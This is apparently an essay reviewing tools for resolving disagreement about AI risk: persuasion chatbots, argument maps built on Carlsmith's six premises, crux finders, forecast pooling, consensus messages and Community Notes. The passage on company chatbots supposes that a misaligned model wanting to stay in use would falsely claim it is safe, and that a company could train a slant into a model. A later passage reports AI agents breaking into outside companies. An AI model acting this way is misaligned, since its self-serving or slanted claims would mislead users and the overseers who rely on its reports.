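There appears to be no published randomised trial of a chatbot on AI risk itself. People have built such chatbots, though, and their makers' comments show how hard it is to judge them without a trial.

Mikhail Samin built a chatbot that answers personal objections and argues for taking AI risk seriously. He announced it in October 2025 under the title *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, slang for convincing people that AI could wipe out humanity. Users rate the conversation on a scale that goes up to "completely changed my mind". Samin found the high ratings encouraging but listed reasons to doubt them. People who leave a rating may be unusual. Some users gave a zero because they already agreed, while some AI safety researchers responded positively although they were presumably already convinced. The rating therefore mixes persuasion with approval and prior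 agreement. Collecting users' estimates of the risk before and after the conversation would separate these.

AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, has its own chatbot. In a comment on Samin's announcement, someone involved said the chatbot had improved a lot but the team still hadn't managed to make it curious about its users. The commenter added that AI models tend to stick to whatever view is in their instructions. The lack of curiosity may not matter much for persuasion, given how poorly deep canvassing did, but it matters a great deal for finding out why someone disagrees. If a user says "people could switch it off" and the chatbot replies with a dozen facts about hacking, it may never find out that the user's real doubt is whether AI would want to resist.

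Chatbots would probably shift views on AI risk less than they have shifted belief in conspiracy theories. Most of those theories are false, and a model can draw on plenty of published evidence against them. On AI risk, well-informed people disagree, and much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The political experiments are a closer match, but their effects were moderate and faded, and the participants were members of the public. The sceptical forecasters who spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk in 2023 barely changed their views, and there is little reason to expect ten minutes with a chatbot to change them more, unless the chatbot has evidence they haven't seen.

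### When an AI company's model gives the advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about the dangers of AI will probably ask one made by a company that sells AI. The company has an interest in the answer and controls the chatbot's training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Users couldn't have seen either difference.

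Velez and colleagues found that a hidden instruction to argue in passing achieved very little, which is somewhat reassuring about secret campaigns. But their result doesn't cover someone who asks directly whether AI could kill everyone. Chatbots are persuasive in that kind of conversation, and a slanted answer wouldn't look out of place. Velez and colleagues also changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could train a slant into the model itself.

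A model's statements about its own safety are especially weak evidence. A safe model would probably say it was safe, but so would a misaligned one that wanted to stay in use, so the claim does little to distinguish them. A warning from the model is not much more informative, because training can produce that answer too. Users can still weigh a model's arguments and check its sources, but they shouldn't count its opinion as that of another expert.

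Distrust would also affect who is persuaded. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. If people who distrust AI also tend to worry more about its risks, a company's reassuring chatbot would mostly reassure people who were already calm, widening the belief gap. A chatbot that gave warnings would persuade the calm group more and could narrow the gap, whether or not the warnings were right.

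As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, so outside auditors can repeatedly ask it the same questions and see whether its answers change. That would catch a company that altered what its model says about AI risk before a vote on regulation, but not a slant that was there from the start, because people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Asking models from several developers the same questions would expose some differences, but it can't remove a bias that all the developers share as sellers of AI.

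## Do maps of the argument help people find where they disagree?

An argument map sets out the main claims together, so people can go straight to the one they doubt, whereas a chatbot can easily answer an objection the user doesn't hold. Several people have built maps of the AI risk dispute, some as guides that branch by objection and others as calculators that break p(doom) into parts. Both kinds can show where two people differ, but there appears to be no published test of whether they make anyone's view more accurate or bring opponents closer together.

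### A guide that branches by objection

Lukas Trötzmüller and Vael Gates turned their interviews with doubters and AI researchers into an interactive guide. It has five chapters, on when generally capable AI will arrive, why AI systems don't always do what people want, what incentives such systems would have, how AI might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. Most chapters open with an argument, and readers mark whether they agree. Those who disagree choose from a list of objections, most of them taken from Gates's interviews. Each objection links to a short page of counterarguments, which readers can mark as plausible or not. At the end, readers see their answers next to the average visitor's.

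The list of objections is fixed, so someone whose reason isn't on it has to pick the nearest one. Trötzmüller and Gates also worried that readers who chose an objection and then got a lot of text against it might hold to it more firmly, and that the guide could do more harm than good.

The guide also replies only to readers who reject an argument. Those who accept it can move on without seeing the case against it. The guide's stated aim wasn't necessarily to convince, but if its readers became more worried, this one-sided design could explain it. The order of the arguments may matter too, since estimates in the AI Impacts polls fell when a list of counterarguments came last.

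Public feedback on the guide consists of a few comments. One reader found it more engaging than other introductions and suggested displaying the number of people who had finished it, which the announcement did not include.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known attempt to break the risk into parts is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides one route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%.

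The table applies the six premises, in shortened form, to two invented users.

| Premise (assuming those above it) | Doubter | Worried user | Worried ÷ doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
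| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 70% | 1.40 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| All six | 1.2% | 9.6% | 7.9 |

The two users never differ by more than 20 percentage points on a premise, yet the worried user's final estimate is almost eight times the doubter's. The last column shows where the gap comes from. The fifth premise contributes most, even though they are also 20 points apart on three others, because 40% is double 20% while 80% is only a third more than 60%. If the doubter accepted the worried user's figure for the fifth premise, the doubter's total would double to 2.4%. If the worried user accepted the doubter's figure instead, the worried user's total would halve to 4.8%. These two would learn more from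 discussing whether people could contain a misbehaving AI than from discussing when it will arrive.

A real comparison had a similar result. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Their figures for the first three were higher than Carlsmith's, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and their figures for the last three were far lower, at 25%, 5% and 40%. So the superforecasters accepted that people would build such systems and that making them safe would be hard, but doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as they did.

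Agreeing on some premises would have pushed Carlsmith and the superforecasters further apart. If Carlsmith had adopted their figures for the first three premises, his original estimate of 5% would have risen to about 10%, while their overall estimate was 1%. The sixth premise, that a future in which AI systems hold the power would be a disaster, involves a different kind of disagreement. Carlsmith considers it largely a philosophical question, and no forecast can settle it.

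Finding the disputed steps didn't resolve the dispute. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reasons and moved only somewhat towards their estimate. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 also still disagreed at the end.

### Can multiplying steps mislead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Once Trump, who went on to win, had passed four of them, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

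Part of the problem is that people dislike giving extreme probabilities. If someone divides an event into ten steps and gives each step a probability of at most 80%, their overall estimate can't exceed 11%, however likely the event is.

People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI competently. If they do, each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and if they don't, each has a 90% chance. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both fail. The right answer is 41%, because the failure of the first safeguard is strong evidence of incompetence, which raises the second safeguard's chance of failure to 82%.

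The responses to Carlsmith's report show signs of this bias. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, though a group's medians don't have to multiply to its overall estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report and later worked on "AI 2027", is a clearer case because the figures come from one person. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but the overall estimate was 65%. Some of that difference may come from routes to disaster that the six premises leave out.

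The multiplication is sound, and people who skip it may not notice how much has to happen before a catastrophe. The bias can also run the other way. Cappelen's *AI Survival Stories* organises the question around how humanity might survive. A user who avoids extreme figures and estimates several steps towards survival will tend to overestimate the risk. A calculator could guard against both errors by asking for an overall p(doom) first and then showing it beside the product. If the two differed widely, users would know that either their steps or their first answer needed more thought.

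People can also do this without software. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) didn't claim that the estimate was right, but tried to write out every assumption behind it so that readers could say which ones they rejected.

### The 2026 map of the doom debate

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, built a more elaborate calculator. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026) present it in *We made a map of the doom debate*. Users choose a danger and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and then work down a tree with four branching points:

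1. Does AI make the danger more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from one AI system or from several?
3. If from one, does that system have an internal model of the danger it is causing?
4. If it does, does it expect the danger to happen?

At each branching point, users estimate how likely each branch is and how likely the catastrophe would be on that branch. The software combines these estimates using the same formula that linked forecasts to cruxes in the 2023 project. For example, someone might think there is an 80% chance that AI makes the catastrophe more likely, and put the risk at 20% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%. Because the tree adds up separate routes to the catastrophe, it is less likely than a single chain to leave some out.

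The *sensitivity analysis* shows how much the total would change if the user changed one number. In this example, raising the danger in AI-driven worlds by ten points adds eight points to the total, while raising the probability of being in such a world by ten points adds only 1.8. Users who are unsure can enter ranges, and the software estimates how much less uncertain their total would be if they knew a particular number exactly.

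The *crux analysis* compares two people's trees. For each number, it calculates how far one person's total would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's figure for that number alone. In Herrington and colleagues' example, A thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance in worlds where the danger comes from several AI systems, and B thinks 15%. Adopting the other's figure would move A's total by 2.2 percentage points and B's by 2.4, which implies that A thinks such worlds are about 44% likely and B about 48%. As with Carlsmith and the superforecasters, adopting the other person's figure sometimes widens the gap, and the software marks those cases.

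This is quicker than a moderated debate, but it identifies a number on which two people differ, not an observation that would change either person's mind. The value-of-information measure used in the 2023 forecasting project comes closer to identifying such an observation. Users can also compare themselves with well-known figures such as Yann LeCun, but an AI model estimated those figures' views from their public statements and they haven't endorsed the results, so a crux found this way may not be a real one.

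### One structure for everyone

Herrington and colleagues wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, so they limited it to mathematical statements. Nobody can dispute the formula, but it is true for any way of dividing up the future. A tree could start with whether it will be raining in London at noon on 1 January 2050, and the probabilities would still add up correctly. The hard part is choosing divisions that matter to the people who disagree.

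The map's first users complained that its questions didn't match the ones they cared about. One thought it basically irrelevant whether an AI has a model of existential catastrophe, and wanted questions about how suddenly AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another commenter's estimate depended mainly on how hard alignment is and whether countries would agree to a strong treaty banning the technology, but neither has its own branch on the map. A defender of the map accepted in reply that some parts would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others".

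The crux analysis is less useful because the tree has no question about how hard alignment is. If two people disagreed only about that, their disagreement would show up as small differences on several branches, and the software might direct them to discuss whether the danger comes from one AI or many.

The structure didn't suit everyone on the team either. One member thought that the group was arguing over numbers before agreeing on what words like "dangerous" meant, and that an early version of the tree had a dozen branches about the AI and only two about the world around it. This person built a separate calculator that defines doom as damage growing faster than people can correct it.

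The clearest reported change of mind was among the people who made the map. While dividing up the scenarios, they realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want the catastrophe. They now think it significantly more likely that a powerful and otherwise well-intentioned AI would cause one by mistake. If building a map teaches more than reading one, two people who disagree might do better to draw their own than to fill in someone else's. Herrington and colleagues did not publish user numbers or a test of the map's effects when they launched it.

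### Maps that ran out of money or users

Earlier projects were more ambitious. Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) used specialist modelling software to connect the claims in the debate, collect estimates for them and calculate the resulting probabilities. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes an alternative that relied less on numbers. Researchers would jointly build a network of policy proposals, arguments, open questions and facts, so that a newcomer could click on a claim and find the replies to it. The developer guessed that this might save more than half the time a literature review takes, but never tested it.

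The project stopped after one to two months. A funder had turned down a grant application, and the developer, who had spent years on projects that "ultimately nobody cared about", had lost motivation. The developer also doubted that number-heavy projects like MTAIR could attract enough contributors to be useful. A commenter wrote that similar tools had "consumed many years of brilliant lives - usually with marginal results".

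These maps take a lot of work before they are useful, and someone then has to keep them up to date. A map of the AI debate drawn in 2022 would have needed big changes by 2026. Kialo, a website where people add points for and against a claim, takes less work because its structure is much simpler, but pros and cons alone don't show how changing one belief should affect another.

The case that argument maps improve thinking comes mostly from education. Surovell (2023), in *Argumentation.io*, calls the benefits of teaching students to map arguments "remarkable", but the article promotes an app that Surovell developed. The claim is also about students who learn to draw maps themselves, usually with an instructor, so we can't infer from it that a sceptic who spends ten minutes on a finished map of AI risk will understand the other side better. A controlled study of that question would have to measure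 understanding and polarisation separately, because people who see exactly why they disagree may like each other more, or less, without changing their estimates.

### Software that looks for the crux

AI could make maps much cheaper by drawing a new one for each pair of people. The most detailed plan is in *Hackathon categories*, a set of project ideas for a hackathon on using AI to improve reasoning. Its "Crux Finder" would work in rounds:

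1. A language model questions each person separately.
2. It writes a summary of where their views differ, suggests what might explain the differences and drops the implausible suggestions.
3. Each person comments on the result.
4. The model revises the summary, and the process repeats until it stops changing much.

This would avoid forcing everyone into one structure. But a model could also pick something that both people consider important but that barely affects their estimates, as happened with instrumental convergence in the 2023 forecasting project. A crux finder should therefore have both people state what their p(doom) would be if they changed their minds about the supposed crux.

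One of the roughly 40 participants in the hackathon used an AI model to look for cruxes in a long-running *New York Times* debate column between a liberal and a conservative. The results looked good on informal inspection, but the project had no working demonstration. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia and Parent, 2026) extends the idea with a design in which AI agents question students and build a map of each person's argument and a shared map for the group. The paper illustrates how people would use the design but doesn't test whether it works.

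The hackathon's "Argument Parser" would instead separate a piece of writing into its evidence, inferences and unstated assumptions. Similar tools already exist. Arizona State University researchers built Skeptik, a browser tool that explains logical fallacies in news articles. Caulfield, in *How to use the Well-Grounded AI Argument Analyzer*, offers a tool that runs inside ChatGPT, and would like funding to prove its value.

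Two better-funded efforts have similar aims. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks in 2025 building tools for reasoning and coordination. *Confidence Interval* (Tan, 2025) presents one of these tools, which is meant to help students turn a thin argument into a robust one in 15 minutes. Two other fellows used AI to chart what people were already saying about AI. One sorted about 740 influential Twitter accounts into five worldviews. The other compared posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, and found 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, some of them duplicates. The model sometimes cited a post as evidence for a claim when the post meant the opposite, for example because the writer was joking. A parser that misread a sceptic's sarcasm in the same way would add a claim to the map that the sceptic rejects.

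*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, covers about 20 possible technologies. The closest to a crux finder is "fast facilitation", which would quickly show a group where its members agree and disagree. Another, "rhetoric highlighting", would flag persuasive but misleading sentences. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes it in more detail. Forethought presents these as early sketches to encourage developers, not as products. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a respondent wrote that several fellowship projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain.

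A reader in the same discussion worried that half of the intended users would think the underlying AI model was biased to the left and the other half to the right, even if it was perfectly fair. The reader suggested building a separate model and publishing all its training data. Experts could then look for bias, but few users could check the data themselves. A crux finder allows a simpler safeguard, because each of its two users can reject an inaccurate summary of their own view.

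## Do pooled forecasts and statements of expert consensus persuade doubters?

A pooled forecast combines many views into one number that a reader can take in within seconds, whereas a map of the argument keeps the views separate so that people can compare them. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that such numbers are useful because people who debate policy on extinction rarely say what probability they are starting from, so they can't tell how far apart they are. With a published figure, someone can say that they are much less worried than the experts and explain why, even if the experts turn out to be wrong. Karger doesn't expect the figure to be enough by itself, because a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online.

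### One pair of forecasts, several averages

The two sides of the 2023 forecasting project ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The *arithmetic mean* of the two is about 10%. The *geometric mean of odds* is the compromise that the project's researchers used when a pair disagreed about how likely a crux was:

pooled odds = √(first odds × second odds)

A probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 0.0012, and 20% to odds of 0.25. The square root of their product is about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. The two methods' answers differ by a factor of almost six.

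The sceptic's degree of confidence barely affects the arithmetic mean. If the sceptic's forecast fell tenfold, to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would drop to 0.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers this an advantage of the geometric method, because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. But the method also allows one extremely confident person to dominate the result. For Claire, the sceptic at 0.0000001%, and Riley, the concerned participant at 30%, the arithmetic mean is 15% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.002%.

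Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method is correct. Averaging is right if only one of the forecasts applies and nobody knows which. The geometric method is right if, for example, both forecasters are repeating the same evidence. If they have seen independent evidence but started from the same probability, the right method is to multiply their odds and divide by the odds they started from. The table applies these rules to 0.12% and 20%.

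| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Multiplying odds, if both started at 50% | 0.03% |
| Multiplying odds, if both started at 1% | 2.9% |
| Multiplying odds, if both started at 0.1% | 23% |

If both people started at 50%, each has seen evidence against a catastrophe, so the pooled forecast is lower than either person's own forecast. If both started at 0.1%, each has seen evidence for a catastrophe, so the pooled forecast is higher than either.

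None of these rules fits the AI dispute well. The 2023 forecasters had spent eight weeks discussing the same material, so their evidence wasn't independent. They disagreed mostly about how the world normally works, and if one outlook is right and the other wrong, averaging their probabilities seems to fit best. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours averaging in a similar case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10% and you don't know which to trust. But a plain average assumes that both outlooks are equally likely to be right, which is what sceptics and worried people dispute. A reader who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should weight the forecasts accordingly, which gives 2.1% instead of the plain average of 10%.

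Forecasting tournaments don't settle the choice either. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which organisers improved their scores by *extremising*, or pushing a pooled forecast further from 50%, which makes sense if forecasters tend to be too cautious. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, a moderate amount of extremising, would cut the 1.7% to 0.23%. But those scores were for questions with known answers, and nobody knows whether people are too cautious or too bold about extinction.

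The choice of pooling method can also change a decision. Tammet and colleagues show that different methods often give the same answer about whether something is more likely than not, but different answers about whether its probability exceeds a lower threshold. Someone who would support strict rules on AI if the risk exceeded 5% would support them at 10% but not at 1.7%.

### Why a tool should show the spread

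Neither 10% nor 1.7% describes what either group thinks. Doubters can object that nearly all of the 10% comes from the worried forecasters, and worried readers can object that the sceptics' extreme confidence lowered the figure to 1.7%.

Reporting the median avoids the choice between averages, but when a panel is split into two camps, replacing one member can change the result drastically. Suppose six people say 0.12% and five say 20%. The median is 0.12%. If the organisers replace one sceptic with a worried forecaster who also says 20%, the median rises to 20%, so critics would have good reason to ask who chose the panel's members.

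In the first results from LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A tool could show this disagreement by plotting every forecast as a dot, coloured by group. Separating the groups matters because the 2023 forecasters expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, which a single pooled forecast would hide.

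The way a survey asks for a probability can affect the result more than the way the answers are pooled. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with a "1 in X" chance, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second, a far larger gap than the one between sceptics and worried forecasters. A tool that collects estimates from the public could ask for both formats and show users when their two answers conflict.

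### Learning what experts think

A consensus message tells people how many experts agree on something, so they don't have to interpret a probability. Researchers have tested such messages mainly on climate change. Večkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three texts. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group also read that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis, and a control group read an unrelated text.

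The 97% message made people's estimates of the scientific consensus more accurate, raising them by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. It changed their own views much less. Belief that humans cause climate change rose by 0.10, belief that it is happening by 0.06 and worry by 0.05. The estimated effect on support for public action was only 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect.

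The message didn't polarise people. Those on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus the most, mainly because they had started further from the truth. People may still reject facts that threaten their group, but this fact is not much of a threat, since a doubter can accept that scientists agree and still think they are wrong. The sample also contained few determined doubters. Večkalov and colleagues recruited through social media, 68% of participants had a degree, and the average participant already put the consensus at 85%.

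AI risk has no equivalent of the 97% consensus on climate change. The closest comparison is the message that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, which did no better than the simpler 97% message. Večkalov and colleagues suggest that people already had a fairly accurate idea of the 88% figure, and that even a little visible dissent can weaken a message. If 12% dissent is enough to do that, it would be much harder to persuade people with a message about AI researchers' views, since the median researcher gives extinction or a comparable outcome a 5% chance and many give far less. Such a message could also reassure people who had put the risk above 5%, as may have happened in the AI Impacts poll.

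Researchers agree more about priorities. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted work on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority. A message citing that figure would be accurate and could surprise doubters who think only a fringe is worried. Anyone planning such a message should first ask doubters to guess the figure, because there is no misperception to correct if they already guess about 70%.

### Two consensus documents on AI

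In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of others. The organisers wanted to publicise that many experts took the danger seriously.

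The statement avoids dissent by leaving out almost everything the signatories might dispute. It gives no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign it, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The list of signatories shows that concern extends beyond a fringe, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the experts who would have refused to sign. The 97% figure for climate change is more informative because it is a share of a whole group.

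No published experiment seems to have tested the statement on doubters. The statement came out during the 2023 forecasting project. Some worried forecasters in that project lowered their estimates because people were taking the danger more seriously, while the sceptics' median hardly moved. So the statement may have narrowed the gap slightly, but too much else happened that spring to be sure. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups found warnings from company leaders unconvincing, so the leaders' signatures may put some readers off.

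The International AI Safety Report describes what the evidence shows and where experts disagree, instead of looking for a sentence everyone can sign. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. The report doesn't pool these views into a probability or recommend particular policies.

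Judging by the climate evidence, openness about dissent may make the report less persuasive than a confident claim of consensus. But a doubter who knows Yann LeCun's views would quickly spot a false claim of consensus and have a reason to distrust the rest of the report. The report is probably most useful to doubters on narrower questions, such as what current AI systems can do, where evidence can produce real agreement. Even on those questions it dates quickly: the second edition stated that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and later that year AI agents broke into outside companies. It is unknown whether the report has changed any doubter's mind.

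### Making forecasts instead of reading them

Forecasting might moderate the views of the people who do it, even if their forecasts persuade nobody else. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes proposed this in a 2019 study in *Cognition*. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) quotes their reasoning. People often talk about politics in stark alternatives, such as whether Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war or save factory workers. A tournament makes them replace these with probabilities and then see how accurate they were.

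The study followed a two-year tournament about events in the United States. According to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and training, active participants had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. They also rated both their own politics and the other side's as more moderate. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, concludes that habitual forecasters "may turn into better people".

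That reading is generous, because Good Judgment reports the direction of these differences but not their size. People with fixed views may also lose interest in a tournament when they keep scoring badly, so some of the difference could come from who stayed active. Participants could also become more moderate without becoming more accurate. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which is a closer test for AI, the two sides' estimates of AI risk didn't converge, though participants may still have come to think better of each other.

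*Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and earn money if they are right. The first involved 143 Americans, about half of whom said global warming wasn't happening. Some received $20 to bet on climate events for about a month, and the rest did nothing. Betting had no overall effect on concern. Bettors who won more became more concerned, but this comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

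The second experiment recruited 1,005 people with less extreme views. For 35 days they could bet on one new question a day, about climate for one group and about sports and entertainment for the control group. On a seven-point scale, the climate bettors ended up 0.12 points more concerned than the control group and 0.13 points more supportive of action. Their clearest gain was in climate knowledge, where they averaged 10.0 on a test against the control group's 8.4. The analysis covered only the 664 people who had placed at least 15 bets and wagered at least $10, so it offers little evidence about people who lost interest.

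The market raised concern slightly, and by about the same amount whatever people had thought at the start, so it did not narrow the gap in concern. Support for action, however, rose more among conservatives.

Cerf and colleagues had expected the market to work by making people lose money on false beliefs. Their results cast doubt on that. The thresholds they set for the first questions made almost all of those questions resolve in the sceptics' favour, yet concern rose anyway, and as much among losers as among winners. Perhaps thinking about the climate every day for five weeks had more effect than the money. Cerf and colleagues accept that they can't identify the mechanism.

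A market on AI would depend just as heavily on who wrote the questions. Bets on benchmark scores would test views about progress rather than danger, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Organisers would need questions about nearer harms, such as how many companies will report break-ins by AI agents in the next six months.

### A forecast that meant something else

Readers of a pooled forecast have to trust its publisher to describe it correctly. In its first report, published in November 2025, LEAP misdescribed a prominent result. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" progress would best describe AI by 2030, a scenario in which AI could outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The question experts answered was what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the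 end of 2030.

Bouchard, who doubts that AI will advance nearly that fast, spotted the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, then showed that LEAP had mixed up three questions. The table gives the best answers for an expert who actually thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance.

| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
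| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

The second answer assumes that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. For the third, the expert expects about 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 20% if it isn't. Weighted by the same probabilities, these average 35%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of each error. If the rule had penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%.

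The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the result as an answer to the first. An expert who made the same assumptions and answered 23% to the third question would believe that rapid progress had less than a 5% chance, so the main text could mislead readers.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows how many others misread it too, the 23% is hard to interpret even when it is described correctly.

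The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, whereas people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, making a direct forecast impossible to score. Karger also objected that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. But an answer about the panel depends on both what someone believes about AI and how much they trust the panel. Someone could answer 50% because they trust the panel and think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or because they think the panellists will vote at random. The question therefore doesn't distinguish doubters who disagree with the experts about AI from those who distrust the experts. titotal suggests asking people directly what they expect, then adding a second question that can be scored.

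The institute corrected the report within about three weeks of Bouchard's first criticism. Bouchard thanked it publicly, so admitting the mistake may have won back some of the trust the institute had lost, though nobody measured the loss or the recovery. Corrections don't always reach people who read about a result elsewhere. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported that experts were putting "23% odds" on rapid progress.

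A later LEAP summary was misleading because it left out a caveat. In February 2026, the institute wrote on its blog that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting, because the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report included the caveat. Many forecasters thought the benchmark favoured AI, partly because many of its questions covered data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and that an early win might overstate AI's skill. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in playing down AI's, but the blog did leave out the caveat. An information tool would consist mostly of short summaries like this one, so it should show every forecast beside the exact question forecasters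 answered.

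## Can tools that search for common ground reduce polarisation?

Some tools look for statements that people on opposite sides both accept, instead of combining forecasts into a number. Developers have used them mostly on party politics and online misinformation, and occasionally on rules for AI.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, distinguish two kinds of polarisation that such a tool might reduce. *Issue polarisation* is how extreme people's positions are, and *affective polarisation* is hostility towards those who hold the opposite position. Either can fall without the other. For example, two groups can become less hostile to each other while disagreeing as much as before.

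### How Community Notes picks a note

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ranking content by this kind of agreement, rather than by total approval, is called *bridging*.

X, then called Twitter, started with a simpler rule and published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. A large enough group of like-minded users could therefore push through a note that everyone else thought was wrong. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, describe the replacement in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name. The software predicts every rating with one formula:

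predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The baseline is how positive ratings are overall, and leniency is how much more generous a rater is than others. The last term is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. No one enters raters' politics into the software. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike.

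Whether a note is published depends on the third term, the note's helpfulness, which is the approval that the other terms can't explain. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), helpfulness must reach 0.40. As a further safeguard, the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and X applies some other minimum requirements.

Suppose 90 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 each rate two notes. The baseline is 0.4, and every rater has the average leniency of zero.

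| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total approval | 90% | 81% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | +0.05 |
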